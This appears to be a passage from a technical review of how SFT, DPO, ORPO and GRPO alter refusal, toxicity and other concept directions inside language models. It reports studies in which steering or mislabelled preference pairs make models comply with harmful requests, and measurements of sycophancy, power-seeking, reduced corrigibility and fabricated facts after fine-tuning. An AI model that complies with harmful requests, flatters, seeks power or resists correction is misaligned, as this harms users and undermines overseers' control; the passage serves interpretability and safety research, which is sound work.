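| Gemma 2 9B | 43.2% → 35.2% | 36.0% → 17.2% | 3.2% → 2.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 32.8% → 5.6% | 32.4% → 30.8% | 16.4% → 7.6% |

Reasoning SFT gave the most steerable Gemma model and the least steerable Qwen model. Part of the large effect in Qwen may be general damage, since steering also cut the SFT checkpoint's accuracy on knowledge questions from 59% to 30%. Almost no attacks succeeded against the ORPO Gemma model even without steering, so steering could prevent few more. When Nguyen and colleagues instead steered this model away from refusal, its refusals of harmless requests fell from 31.6% to 20.4%.

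### How far does this isolate the method?

SFT and reasoning SFT have the same objective and differ only in the text that the model imitates, so the larger differences in direction are evidence that the content of the answers matters. Nguyen and colleagues instead attribute the differences to the training objective and describe the training data as fixed. Only the comparison between SFT and ORPO could show an effect of preference training.

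The training data also differed in that comparison. The SFT runs used 20,000 prompts: 16,000 harmless instructions and 4,000 prompts from the safety dataset BeaverTails. ORPO needs a rejected answer for every prompt, so Nguyen and colleagues matched the safety prompts with the original BeaverTails data and obtained 11,179 prompts. With three passes and batches of 128, ORPO had about 262 updates and SFT had 469. The ORPO set also appears to contain none of the harmless instructions. A model trained only on safety data might well refuse more attacks whatever its loss function, so the 3.4% for Gemma is poor evidence that preference training helps.

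These differences in data should push the SFT and ORPO directions apart. The two were still the closest pair, so their similarity probably doesn't come from the choice of prompts. The remaining gap is harder to explain, since it could come from the preference term, the missing harmless prompts or the shorter training.

The direction for reasoning SFT may also differ because of when refusal begins. The Gemma and Qwen reasoning checkpoints start with reasoning whether or not the request is harmful. Researchers usually measure the refusal direction at the end of the prompt, where these models are about to reason rather than refuse, so a difference in means there could miss most of the refusal component. Llama provides a partial check, because its reasoning checkpoint often refused direct harmful requests without reasoning first. Its direction still differed more from the SFT and ORPO directions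 than those two differed from each other, so timing is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

These results may not hold for DPO. Unlike ORPO, DPO has no imitation term and is anchored to a reference model, usually the SFT checkpoint it starts from. In this experiment, ORPO started from a base model that still had to learn to answer in chat format. Repeating the experiment with DPO in place of ORPO, using the same preferred answers as SFT, would be a more direct test.

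### How DPO reduces toxicity

Most of the evidence on how DPO works inside a model comes from comparing a checkpoint before and after DPO, without an SFT run alongside. The work started with toxicity in GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million parameters. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) describe each MLP layer as a sum over neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i g(k_i^{\top} x)\, v_i$$

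The key vector $k_i$ determines how strongly neuron $i$ responds to the residual stream $x$, $g$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and the neuron then adds the value vector $v_i$ to the stream. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments and looked for the neurons whose value vectors were closest in direction to the probe. Many of these vectors made insults and swear words more likely.

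Lee and colleagues found that DPO cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, although every set of weights kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its pre-DPO version. The toxic value vectors remained, but their neurons fired less. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to an offset that moved the residual stream away from the regions where those neurons respond. When the researchers multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, the toxicity score rose back to 0.458. This shows that the neurons still worked. It is weaker evidence that DPO acted mainly by making them fire less, because amplifying them that much might have made almost any model more toxic.

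Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested that explanation in four models. In each original model, they set selected neurons to their average activations after DPO to measure how much of the drop in toxicity those neurons account for. They also tried subtracting the toxicity probe's direction at the last layer of the original model. The table gives the toxicity scores.

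| | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Original, 256 most toxic neurons set to DPO values | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Original, four large groups of neurons set to DPO values | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| Original, probe direction subtracted | 0.310 | 0.335 | 0.260 | 0.350 |

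The 256 most toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5–24% of DPO's effect, and the rest came from small shifts across the whole network. DPO lowered the activations of many neurons that write towards toxicity and raised those of many that write away from it. Dividing these neurons again by whether their activations were initially positive or negative gives the four groups. The groups exclude the 42–48% of neurons whose changes increased toxicity, which helps to explain how the groups could outperform DPO itself in two models.

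The last row is the most relevant to concept directions. Yang and colleagues had found a single vector before any DPO, and subtracting it achieved between 50% and 94% of DPO's reduction. Moving the original model along a direction it already had could therefore reproduce a large part of what DPO did.

The training data made this result likely, however. Lee and colleagues used their toxicity probe to guide GPT-2 in generating the toxic answers, so preferred and rejected answers differed along the probe's direction by design. Yang and colleagues used the same method. Answers in ordinary preference data differ in many ways at once. A concept direction can also change when the value vectors don't, because the difference in means depends on how strongly neurons fire on each class of text as well as on their value vectors, and DPO changed how strongly they fire.

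Lee and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the reference model keeps DPO's changes small and spread out. They did not train a version without that penalty, and a short run on about 6,000 pairs might have changed the weights little anyway.

### Does DPO add a single vector?

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, make a stronger claim, that DPO in effect adds one steering vector to the model's activations. Their argument starts at the output. A model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final activation $h(x)$ by that token's output vector $e_y$. For a preferred token $y^{+}$ and a rejected token $y^{-}$, the normalising constants cancel, so

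$$\log \pi(y^{+} \mid x) - \log \pi(y^{-} \mid x) = h(x)^{\top}(e_{y^{+}} - e_{y^{-}})$$

Moving $h(x)$ along $e_{y^{+}} - e_{y^{-}}$ widens this gap fastest. Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO pushes activations in roughly the same direction for any prompt.

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) point out in *MetaSteer* that this conclusion doesn't follow from the equation. Each pair of tokens has its own difference vector, and a preference dataset contains many pairs, so whether the pushes line up is an empirical question. For whole answers, the equation also holds exactly only where the two answers first diverge, because the model then predicts from different texts.

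Raina and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on two general preference datasets and measured how the final-layer activation shifted for each held-out prompt. Most of these shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.92–0.96 with the average shift. When they decomposed the shifts into independent directions, the second was typically less than a tenth as strong as the first. Subtracting an average vector from the trained model's activations made it behave much like the original model.

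The evidence is limited, though. A general change in style or in favoured opening words would show most clearly in the final layer, while researchers usually extract concept directions from earlier layers. Raina and colleagues also give no matching figures for SFT, and any training that changes how a model begins its answers might shift the final layer fairly uniformly.

Even if they are right, a single added vector need not disturb a concept direction. Suppose DPO moves each activation by $a(x)\,v$, where the vector $v$ is fixed and the amount $a(x)$ depends on the input. With $\bar{a}^{+}$ and $\bar{a}^{-}$ for the average amounts on examples with and without the concept,

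$$d_{\text{new}} = d_{\text{old}} + (\bar{a}^{+} - \bar{a}^{-})\,v$$

If DPO moves both classes equally, the last term is zero and the difference in means doesn't change. If it moves one class further, the direction turns towards $v$. For example, if $d_{\text{old}}$ has length 10 and harmful prompts move 5 units further than harmless ones at right angles to it, the cosine between the old and new directions is 0.89. If $v$ lies along $d_{\text{old}}$, the direction stays fixed and only the distance between the classes changes. So the report of a shared shift doesn't establish whether concept directions survive. That would require measuring the shift separately for each class.

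Other work supports a compact change more than a single vector. *Alignment may be localized*, a post on LessWrong, describes transplanting layers from a preference-tuned model into its base model. This made the base model more likely to produce the answers that people preferred, and a low-rank version of the change, confined to a few directions, kept nearly the full effect. The important layers were mostly in the middle of the network, whereas Raina and colleagues found the strongest compression in the upper layers.

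Jafari and colleagues used the DPO loss to train small adapters on a model's attention layers, with preference pairs for many concepts. For each concept, they compared the average shift in activations with a conventional steering vector built from contrasting examples. The two agreed more closely for some concepts than for others. The adapters were meant to steer, so the result may not carry over to ordinary post-training, but it shows that the DPO loss doesn't force a model to use one fixed direction.

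*Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025) uses a steering vector instead of preference training. The method derives candidate vectors from activations on chosen and rejected answers, picks the one that best matches the average activation on chosen answers, and scales it to the length of that average. This relies on the model already having a usable direction for what people prefer before any preference training.

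### Predicting DPO's effects from its data

If DPO moves a model along directions that it already has, it should be possible to predict the effects from the preference pairs before training. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, tried this on OLMo 3 7B. They measured how strongly the model's answers expressed a range of values at each stage, and found that safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. For the prediction, they took the difference in activations between the two answers in each preference pair and its dot product with a direction for each value. In symbols, the predicted change for value $k$ is proportional to

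$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[(h(x, y_w) - h(x, y_l))^{\top} u_k\big]$$

where $h$ is the activation on an answer and $u_k$ is the direction for the value. A positive result means that the preferred answers lie further along $u_k$ than the rejected ones.

The predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.741 with the changes that DPO produced. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so the method was fairly good at predicting which values would rise or fall relative to others, though not necessarily by how much.

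Sun and colleagues caution that most of the change in values came from the model becoming less inclined to refuse, and that their method was probably picking up this one simpler tendency. If many values move together with refusal, a method that captures only refusal can still rank a long list of them fairly well. The result therefore supports the view that DPO moved OLMo 3 along an existing refusal-related direction, but it is much weaker evidence about the many separate value directions. It also fits Du and colleagues' suggestion that DPO can reduce a model's tendency to refuse.

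A high correlation also can't establish that the preference pairs caused the change in the way the dot products suggest. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) used retraining to test what caused a fault that OLMo 2 7B acquired during DPO. The SFT checkpoint refused almost all harmful requests, but after DPO the model complied with about 7.6% of those that ended with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

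They built a vector for this behaviour entirely from the SFT checkpoint's activations. They ran that checkpoint on harmful answers written by the DPO model and on refusals written by the SFT model, then averaged the difference in activations over 150 prompts. Adding twice this vector to the SFT checkpoint's activations raised compliance on such prompts from 0% to 29%, but had little effect when the formatting instruction was missing. So the SFT model already had a direction that could produce the behaviour before DPO made it part of the model's normal responses. The two checkpoints' activations on harmful answers had cosine similarities of 0.89–0.96 across layers, so DPO had not moved the activation space very far.

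Xiao and Aranguri then ranked all 378,341 preference pairs by how closely the difference between preferred and rejected answers matched the vector. Many of the top pairs were mislabelled, with a harmful answer marked as preferred over a refusal. Repeating DPO from the SFT checkpoint without the top 30,000 pairs cut the rate of harmful answers from 7.6% to 2.9%, while removing 30,000 random pairs cut it only to 6.7%. Swapping the labels on the top 30,000 cut it to 1.7%, compared with 5.0% for random swaps.

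The retraining shows that pairs pointing along the direction helped to cause the behaviour, but finding those pairs may not have required the model's internal directions. When Xiao and Aranguri removed 30,000 pairs chosen by a language model that rated the answers for toxicity, the rate fell to 3.6%. When they removed only 3,000 pairs, this method did better than the vector (3.5% against 5.1%). They have not yet tried the vector method on SFT, so it is unknown whether imitation also moves models along existing directions as predictably.

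## Does supervised fine-tuning disturb directions more than reinforcement learning on the same task?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) probably disturbs directions more than reinforcement learning does, at least as researchers usually run the two methods. Elcock and colleagues trained the same four models on mathematics and programming, once with SFT and once with GRPO. SFT moved the class means for several concepts closer together, while GRPO left them about as far apart as before. The reason is less clear, because the SFT runs also used higher learning rates, more updates and answers the models had not written themselves. The study also didn't measure whether the directions turned.

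### Seven concepts in four models

The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They had already learned to refuse harmful requests and follow instructions, and the experiments tested how far training on an unrelated task would change this. The tasks came from MATH, a set of competition maths problems, and TACO, a set of programming problems with unit tests. In SFT, the models imitated the reference solutions. In GRPO, they wrote 16 answers to each problem and were rewarded for a correct result or for the share of unit tests passed.

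Elcock and colleagues first measured 15 aspects of behaviour, including refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy, bias and power-seeking. With four models, this gave 60 results, each averaged over the two tasks. They used confidence intervals to classify each result as shifted, unchanged to within 5 percentage points, or indeterminate.

| | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute change (percentage points) | 4.96 | 1.53 |
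| Results that shifted | 18 | 3 |
| Results unchanged to within 5 points | 32 | 47 |
| Indeterminate results | 10 | 10 |

The helpful and harmful changes under SFT roughly balanced, with individual changes ranging from −26 to +18 points. All three shifts under GRPO were in Llama 3.1 8B, which became better at resisting disguised harmful requests and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but made up more facts.

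They then computed difference-in-means directions for seven concepts: refusal, sycophancy, stereotypes, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), self-awareness (what a model claims about its own nature), power-seeking, and coordination with other AI systems. They used activations from the last input token, at the layer that best separated the two classes for that model and concept.

Under SFT, the separation ratio fell below 1 for several concepts and changed markedly for refusal and power-seeking, but it stayed fairly close to 1 for stereotypes and coordination. Under GRPO, it stayed near 1 for most concepts. The paper shows these ratios only as a plot, but the refusal values it reports for a variant of SFT, 0.87 and 0.92, suggest that the drop was moderate. A drop of that size would hardly affect a probe if the classes started far apart.

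The change in distance between the class means also correlated with the change in behaviour.

| Concept | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | −0.95 | −0.98 to −0.88 |
| Refusal | +0.81 | +0.54 to +0.92 |
| Self-awareness | +0.81 | +0.60 to +0.93 |
| Sycophancy | −0.78 | −0.91 to −0.49 |
| Stereotypes | +0.69 | +0.38 to +0.88 |
| Corrigibility | +0.65 | +0.29 to +0.85 |
| Coordination | +0.57 | +0.19 to +0.82 |

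These intervals are about as wide as 20 independent checkpoints would give, but the checkpoints all descend from four models, so the real uncertainty is larger. Pooling the training methods can also inflate the correlations. If SFT changes both the distance and the behaviour while GRPO changes neither, the two will correlate across the pooled checkpoints even if they are unrelated among the SFT models alone.

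The negative signs are a further problem, because Elcock and colleagues interpreted them only after seeing them. One of their suggestions is that the extracted direction may encode the absence of a behaviour. That can't be right, since swapping the two classes reverses the direction but leaves the distance between the means unchanged:

$$\|\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}\| = \|\mu^{-}-\mu^{+}\|$$

They also suggest that some behavioural scores run in the opposite direction, which is possible. Their list of benchmarks marks a lower rate of accepting modification as better, although they describe corrigibility as accepting it. The correlations show that distance and behaviour changed together, but without a prediction made in advance, they don't show that compression weakens a behaviour.

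Intermediate checkpoints give another reason for caution. Under SFT, some behaviours, such as sycophancy, moved away from those of the starting model early in training and then partly recovered. The activations kept moving further from the starting model's throughout, so the behaviour recovered without a return to the original representation.

### Angles, scale and learning rates

Rotation does not change the separation ratio, so Nabi's average cosine of about 0.45 after GRPO is compatible with everything Elcock and colleagues report. The result from Elcock and colleagues supports the claim that GRPO keeps the classes separated, but not the claim that an old steering vector still works.

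The ratio isn't corrected for scale, so smaller activations overall would also lower it. Uniform shrinkage can't fully explain the compression under SFT, because the ratios for stereotypes and coordination hardly changed. But each concept was measured at its own layer, and SFT may have shrunk activations more in some layers than in others.

The training runs differed in several ways besides the method.

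| | SFT (MATH / TACO) | GRPO (MATH / TACO) |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 351 / 420 | 150 / 200 |
| Peak learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ / 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ for both |
| Learning rate over time | Short rise, then a gradual fall | Constant |
| Passes through the data | 3 / 10 | About 2.6 / 8.4 |
| KL coefficient | None | 0.005 |

The runs therefore saw similar amounts of data, but SFT had more opportunity to move the weights. With AdamW, the optimiser used here, one update typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate. Adding up the learning rates over a run gives a rough limit on how far a weight can travel. The SFT schedule averages about half its peak, so for MATH the ratio of the two limits is

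$$\frac{351 \times 2\times10^{-5} \times 0.5}{150 \times 5\times10^{-6}} \approx 4.7$$

For TACO it is 2.1. If learning rates were the main cause of the difference in drift, the gap between SFT and GRPO should be larger on MATH than on TACO. The main behavioural results average the two tasks, so they can't show whether the gap was larger on MATH.

Elcock and colleagues also did not match SFT and GRPO on how much the models improved at the task. They ran SFT for a fixed number of passes and GRPO for a fixed number of updates, by the end of which nearly all GRPO runs had stopped gaining reward. They used only one random seed for each combination of model, task and method.

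The mismatch in learning rates reflects common practice, however. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning usually needs smaller learning rates than SFT, and reports that GRPO became unstable above about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Still, the learning rate is probably not the whole explanation. In *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025), SFT changed the weights much more than reinforcement learning even when both had the same learning rate and amount of data. Discarding part of the weight update hardly affected performance after SFT but clearly reduced it after reinforcement learning. Much of what SFT changes may therefore be unnecessary for the task.

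### Adding a KL penalty to SFT

Elcock and colleagues tested how much GRPO's KL penalty matters by adding one to SFT:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL-SFT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

They tried three strengths on the two 3-billion-parameter models. The table includes 112 finer-grained behavioural results from both tasks, so its averages aren't directly comparable with those for the four models above.

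| β | Shifted | Unchanged to within 5 points | Mean absolute change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary SFT) | 32 | 33 | 4.68 |
| 0.05 | 33 | 30 | 4.26 |
| 0.10 | 27 | 35 | 3.80 |
| 0.50 | 13 | 46 | 2.29 |

The strongest penalty halved the average change and brought the distance between the class means closer to its original value. For Qwen2.5 3B trained on MATH, the refusal ratio was 0.87 at β = 0.05 and 0.92 at higher values, so a stronger penalty removed over a third of the compression seen under the weak one. The penalty applies to good and bad changes alike, and it reduced some improvements too. A strong penalty may also slow learning of the task, which would explain some of the preservation.

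SFT with a KL penalty still preserved behaviour less well than GRPO. The weakest KL coefficient tried in SFT had little effect, and GRPO's coefficient of 0.005 was only a tenth as large. Coefficients are hard to compare between two different losses, so training with no KL penalty is a better test. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran GRPO on Qwen 2.5 7B with and without the penalty. They found that 69.8% of the weights stayed the same with it and 68.8% without it.

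Explicit penalties can thus make SFT less disruptive, but they do not seem to be the main reason reinforcement learning changes the model less. Even without them, GRPO's clipping imposes a weaker constraint. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *The Path Not Taken* that, when updates are small, clipping limits how far the output probabilities can move in one step. In a long training run without a KL penalty, the divergence from the starting model stayed bounded.

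### Learning from the model's own answers

The best-supported explanation is that reinforcement learning trains a model on text it already tends to write. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 50% of the time, correctly in its usual style 40%, and correctly in an unusual style 10%. Keeping only its correct answers gives a target of 80% usual and 20% unusual, which has a KL divergence from the original model of ln(1/0.5) = 0.69. If an SFT dataset contains only correct answers in the unusual style, its target is equally accurate but much further from the original model, with a divergence of ln(1/0.1) = 2.30.

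In general, of all distributions $q$ that give only correct answers, the one closest to the original model $\pi_0$ is the model's own correct answers in their original proportions:

$$\min_{q:\;q(\text{correct})=1} \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0) = -\ln \pi_0(\text{correct})$$

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove that reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the always-correct model closest to the starting model, among those the architecture can represent. The proof relies on conditions that neural networks don't generally meet, so it explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* relates the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning to the two directions of KL divergence. SFT makes the model give some probability to every answer in the dataset, however unlikely that answer was before. Under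 reinforcement learning, correct answers that the model would never write have no influence.

To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o wrote the SFT answers for the first two. The researchers ran GRPO without a KL penalty, trained dozens of models with different settings, and compared each method's best trade-offs between the new task and six older benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, GRPO lost very little on the older benchmarks, while SFT lost a substantial amount. The learning rates overlapped, at 1–9 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 1–5 × 10⁻⁵ for GRPO, so they are a less likely explanation here than in the study by Elcock and colleagues.

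GRPO also differs from SFT by learning from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions to separate the effect of learning from wrong answers from the effect of whose answers the model learns from.

| | Learns from correct answers only | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | 1–0 Reinforce: small shift, little forgetting | GRPO: small shift, little forgetting |
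| Answers from other sources | SFT: larger shift, more forgetting | SimPO: larger shift, more forgetting |

1–0 Reinforce samples answers from the current model and applies SFT to the correct ones. SimPO is a preference method like DPO but without a reference model. Only the source of the answers made a clear difference, so preference optimisation on other models' text may disturb a model about as much as SFT does.

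The amount of forgetting was also more closely related to the KL divergence on the new task than to the training method. The divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting for the language models and 96% for a small image classifier, which the researchers could train hundreds of times. (They measured $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$, the reverse of the quantity in the proof, but in the classifier the KL divergence predicted forgetting well in either direction.) When they chose the classifier's SFT labels to minimise the divergence, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So how much SFT disrupts a model depends largely on what the model is trained to imitate.

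These results concern skills, and only one of the experiments examined the language models' internal activations. Shenfeld and colleagues took SFT and GRPO models with similar accuracy and ran them on random Wikipedia paragraphs, checking whether paragraphs that had similar activations before training still did afterwards. On a scale where 1 means the pattern of similarities was unchanged, the GRPO model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56.

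This is a large difference, but the score has the same blind spot as the separation ratio. It uses only the dot products between activations. If the rows of $X$ are the activations for the different paragraphs and $R$ rotates them all, then

$$(XR)(XR)^{\top} = XRR^{\top}X^{\top} = XX^{\top}$$

and the score doesn't change. GRPO seems to preserve how a model's activations are arranged relative to one another. That makes it likely that a fresh probe will still find a concept, but an old vector could fail if the whole arrangement has turned.

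Forgetting is also not a reliable substitute for measuring activations. In the image classifier, the size of the change in activations explained only about half of the variation in forgetting. A model could therefore keep its skills while its internal directions move, or lose skills while those directions stay the same.

Elcock and colleagues used the datasets' solutions in their SFT runs and the models' own solutions in GRPO. This difference is a plausible cause of the compression they found. Repeating the SFT runs on correct answers sampled from each starting model would test this directly. If the explanation is right, the separation ratios for refusal and power-seeking should move towards 1.

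### Which weights change

Zhu and colleagues looked for the difference between the methods in the weight matrices. Any such matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each part multiplies the input's component along $v_i$ by the singular value $\sigma_i$ and outputs the result along $u_i$. The parts with the largest singular values are called principal and account for the matrix's strongest effects.

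In Qwen3 8B, SFT rotated the principal directions and changed the singular values considerably, while RLVR left both almost unchanged. The same difference appeared between two versions of Qwen3 14B, one trained with SFT and the other with reinforcement learning, which started from the same base model and reached similar mathematics performance. RLVR also changed the weights that matter most to the principal directions less often than chance would predict. When Zhu and colleagues restricted reinforcement learning to those weights, the model learned more slowly and performed worse.

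They attribute this to the structure that pretraining leaves in the weights. To test this, they scrambled selected layers of Qwen3 4B by rotating or reordering their weights in ways that left the model's outputs unchanged. Separate training runs normally changed many of the same weights, but in the scrambled layers this overlap fell to chance, so the pretrained structure influences where updates fall.

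It is less clear that this is specific to reinforcement learning. Part of the theoretical argument is a limit on the angle $\theta$ by which an update $\Delta W$ can rotate the top $k$ directions:

$$\sin\theta \le \frac{\|\Delta W\|_2}{\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1}}$$

If the update has size 0.1 and the gap between the singular values is 1, the principal directions rotate by at most about 6 degrees. This limit applies to any training method, so SFT with equally small updates would preserve the principal directions too. Zhu and colleagues also found the reinforcement learning pattern in Llama 3 models trained with DPO and SimPO, so it doesn't depend on verifiable rewards.

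RLVR could still rotate a weaker concept direction while keeping the principal directions of each weight matrix. Many matrices contribute to a concept direction, so small changes across them could add up, as with DPO's effect on toxicity in GPT-2.

### How many weights change

An earlier explanation was that reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues compared released checkpoints and found that 68.5–96% of weights stayed the same during reinforcement learning or preference training, but 6–15% did during supervised fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a more careful test of equality and found 36–92% for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and 0.6–19% for supervised fine-tuning.

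Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Models are usually stored in bfloat16, which keeps about two to three significant digits, so a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight is lost. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, this takes around 16 full-sized steps in the same direction, compared with four at 2 × 10⁻⁵. Reinforcement learning uses lower learning rates, which makes its updates look sparse.

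The sparsity disappears in the more precise copy of the weights that the optimiser keeps during training. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that only 0.54% of the weights in this copy stayed the same during a GRPO run on a 30-billion-parameter model. Shenfeld and colleagues trained entirely at the higher precision and got the same performance with no sparsity.

The sparse pattern is still somewhat informative because it shows where the changes are small. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. This is consistent with the source of the answers explaining the difference, although the models' learning rates may also have differed.

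The updates that Mukherjee and colleagues examined changed few weights, but as matrices they had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. They could therefore affect activations along almost any direction, so their sparsity would not protect a particular concept direction.

### Constraining SFT directly

If rotation of the principal directions is what makes SFT disruptive, preventing it should remove much of the damage. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests this by adding a penalty to the SFT loss for each weight matrix:

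$$\lambda\,\big\|U_k^{\top}(W - W_0)V_k\big\|_F^2$$

Here $W_0$ is the original matrix, and $U_k$ and $V_k$ contain its top $k$ directions, with $k = 768$. The penalty discourages changes to how the matrix maps its principal input directions to its principal output directions, but does not restrict other changes. The method reduced rotation in the weights and kept the average activations closer to those of the starting model.

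The researchers trained three instruction-tuned models on mathematics and tested them on mathematics and on six other benchmarks, including tests of safety and truthfulness. The table shows changes in average score from the starting model.

| | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, ordinary SFT | −1.00 | +1.28 | +8.06 |
| Mathematics, rotation-preserving SFT | +0.21 | +2.67 | +8.37 |
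| Other benchmarks, ordinary SFT | −6.20 | −1.42 | +1.73 |
| Other benchmarks, rotation-preserving SFT | −4.56 | −0.67 | +1.83 |

The penalty recovered about a quarter of the performance lost on other benchmarks in the 3B model and half in the 7B model, without reducing mathematics scores. This suggests that rotation of the principal directions contributes to the damage but doesn't account for all of it. The study applied reinforcement learning only after SFT, not directly to the starting models, so it can't show how much of the gap between SFT and reinforcement learning the penalty closes. It also didn't measure concept directions.

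Penalising every change to the weights, rather than only changes within the principal block, preserved more of the model's performance on other benchmarks but reduced how much it learned. In a separate test with one answer per question, Qwen2.5 7B scored 55.2 on the other benchmarks, compared with 55.3 before training and 51.1 after ordinary SFT. But in Llama 3.1 8B, the same penalty cut the gain in mathematics from 8 points to 0.6, so a method can appear to preserve a model only because the model learned little.

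Results for dynamic fine-tuning, one of the comparison methods, also show that smaller movement in activations doesn't always mean less damage. This method weights each token's loss by the probability that the model already gives it, so unexpected tokens count for less. The two Qwen models lost less on the other benchmarks with dynamic fine-tuning than with rotation-preserving SFT, although their mathematics scores fell slightly below where they started. Yet the average activations of models trained with dynamic fine-tuning tended to move the furthest from those of the starting model. This movement may not have changed the concept directions, because a shift that both classes share leaves the direction between them unchanged.

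## Do directions still work after a model is trained to reason?

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. Training a model to do this seems to leave most concepts readable from its activations, but it can change where a direction points and the effect of steering with it. The evidence comes from models trained with RLVR, which learn from their own attempts, and from distilled models, which learn by SFT to reproduce the working of a stronger reasoning model. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train its large model DeepSeek-R1, but made the smaller R1-Distill models by SFT on R1's outputs. Results for R1-Distill are therefore evidence about imitation, and we can't use them to infer what RLVR does.

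The choice of loss can affect how training changes a model, even when the data is the same. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues trained six copies of one model on the same reasoning data, each with a different loss. SFT and two variants that filter or reweight the examples by reward changed the weights in almost the same direction, with cosines of at least 0.97. GRPO's update had an extra component at right angles to SFT's. DPO's update lay in a different subspace, and the DPO-trained model's activations ended up much less similar to those of the other models. But all the answers came from a fixed dataset, so this version of GRPO never learned from answers generated by the current model. Learning from such answers is the best-supported explanation for why reinforcement learning usually disturbs a model less than SFT.

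### A rotated direction in Qwen3-0.6B

The average cosine of 0.45 in the rotation example comes from Nabi's study of reinforcement learning. The study builds on work by Hong and colleagues (2025), who reported in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction separates reasoning tasks from tasks that depend on memory. Nabi looked for this direction in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 28 layers, and in a public checkpoint that another developer had trained with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems.

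The reasoning prompts came from GSM8K and MATH-500, and the factual-recall prompts came from the trivia sets PopQA and TriviaQA. Nabi first compared only MATH-500 with PopQA, but prompt length alone separated the two with an AUROC of 0.994. Pairing prompts of nearly equal length left only 20 examples. Nabi then sorted a pool of about 97,000 prompts into bins ten tokens wide and drew 200 reasoning and 200 recall prompts with similar lengths, which reduced the AUROC for length to 0.66.

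At every layer, Nabi computed a difference in means and fitted a logistic regression, using the last token of the prompt.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| AUROC of a fresh probe at the best layer, before and after GRPO | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Direction similarity, difference in means | 0.45 on average, 0.17 at the lowest layer |
| Direction similarity, logistic regression | 0.44 on average, 0.17 at the lowest layer |
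| Representation drift | 0.24 on average, from 0.01 at layer 1 to 0.51 at layer 28 |

The similarity was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around layer 15, and partly recovered after that. Nabi concludes that GRPO kept the information but changed the direction that carries it.

A classifier that used only word counts, weighted by each word's rarity, reached an AUROC of 0.99 on the same prompts. The direction's perfect AUROC may therefore come from differences in vocabulary between maths problems and trivia questions, and it would be hard to train a model that could no longer detect those differences. Even an OLMo model with random weights separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of about 0.9.

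The checkpoint had probably also been trained on some of the problems that define the reasoning class, because Nabi's pool included 7,473 GSM8K problems, the size of that benchmark's training set. GRPO may have moved the activations for these problems more than those for other reasoning prompts. A set of reasoning problems unrelated to GSM8K might show a smaller rotation.

Even within one checkpoint, Nabi's two methods of estimating a direction agree with a cosine of only 0.85 on average, and about 0.73 near layer 15, so a low cosine in the middle layers need not mean that an old direction has become useless. But this disagreement can't explain the fall to 0.17, because Nabi compared each estimator with itself on the same 400 prompts. The difference in means is also a simple average, with no fitting that could give a different result.

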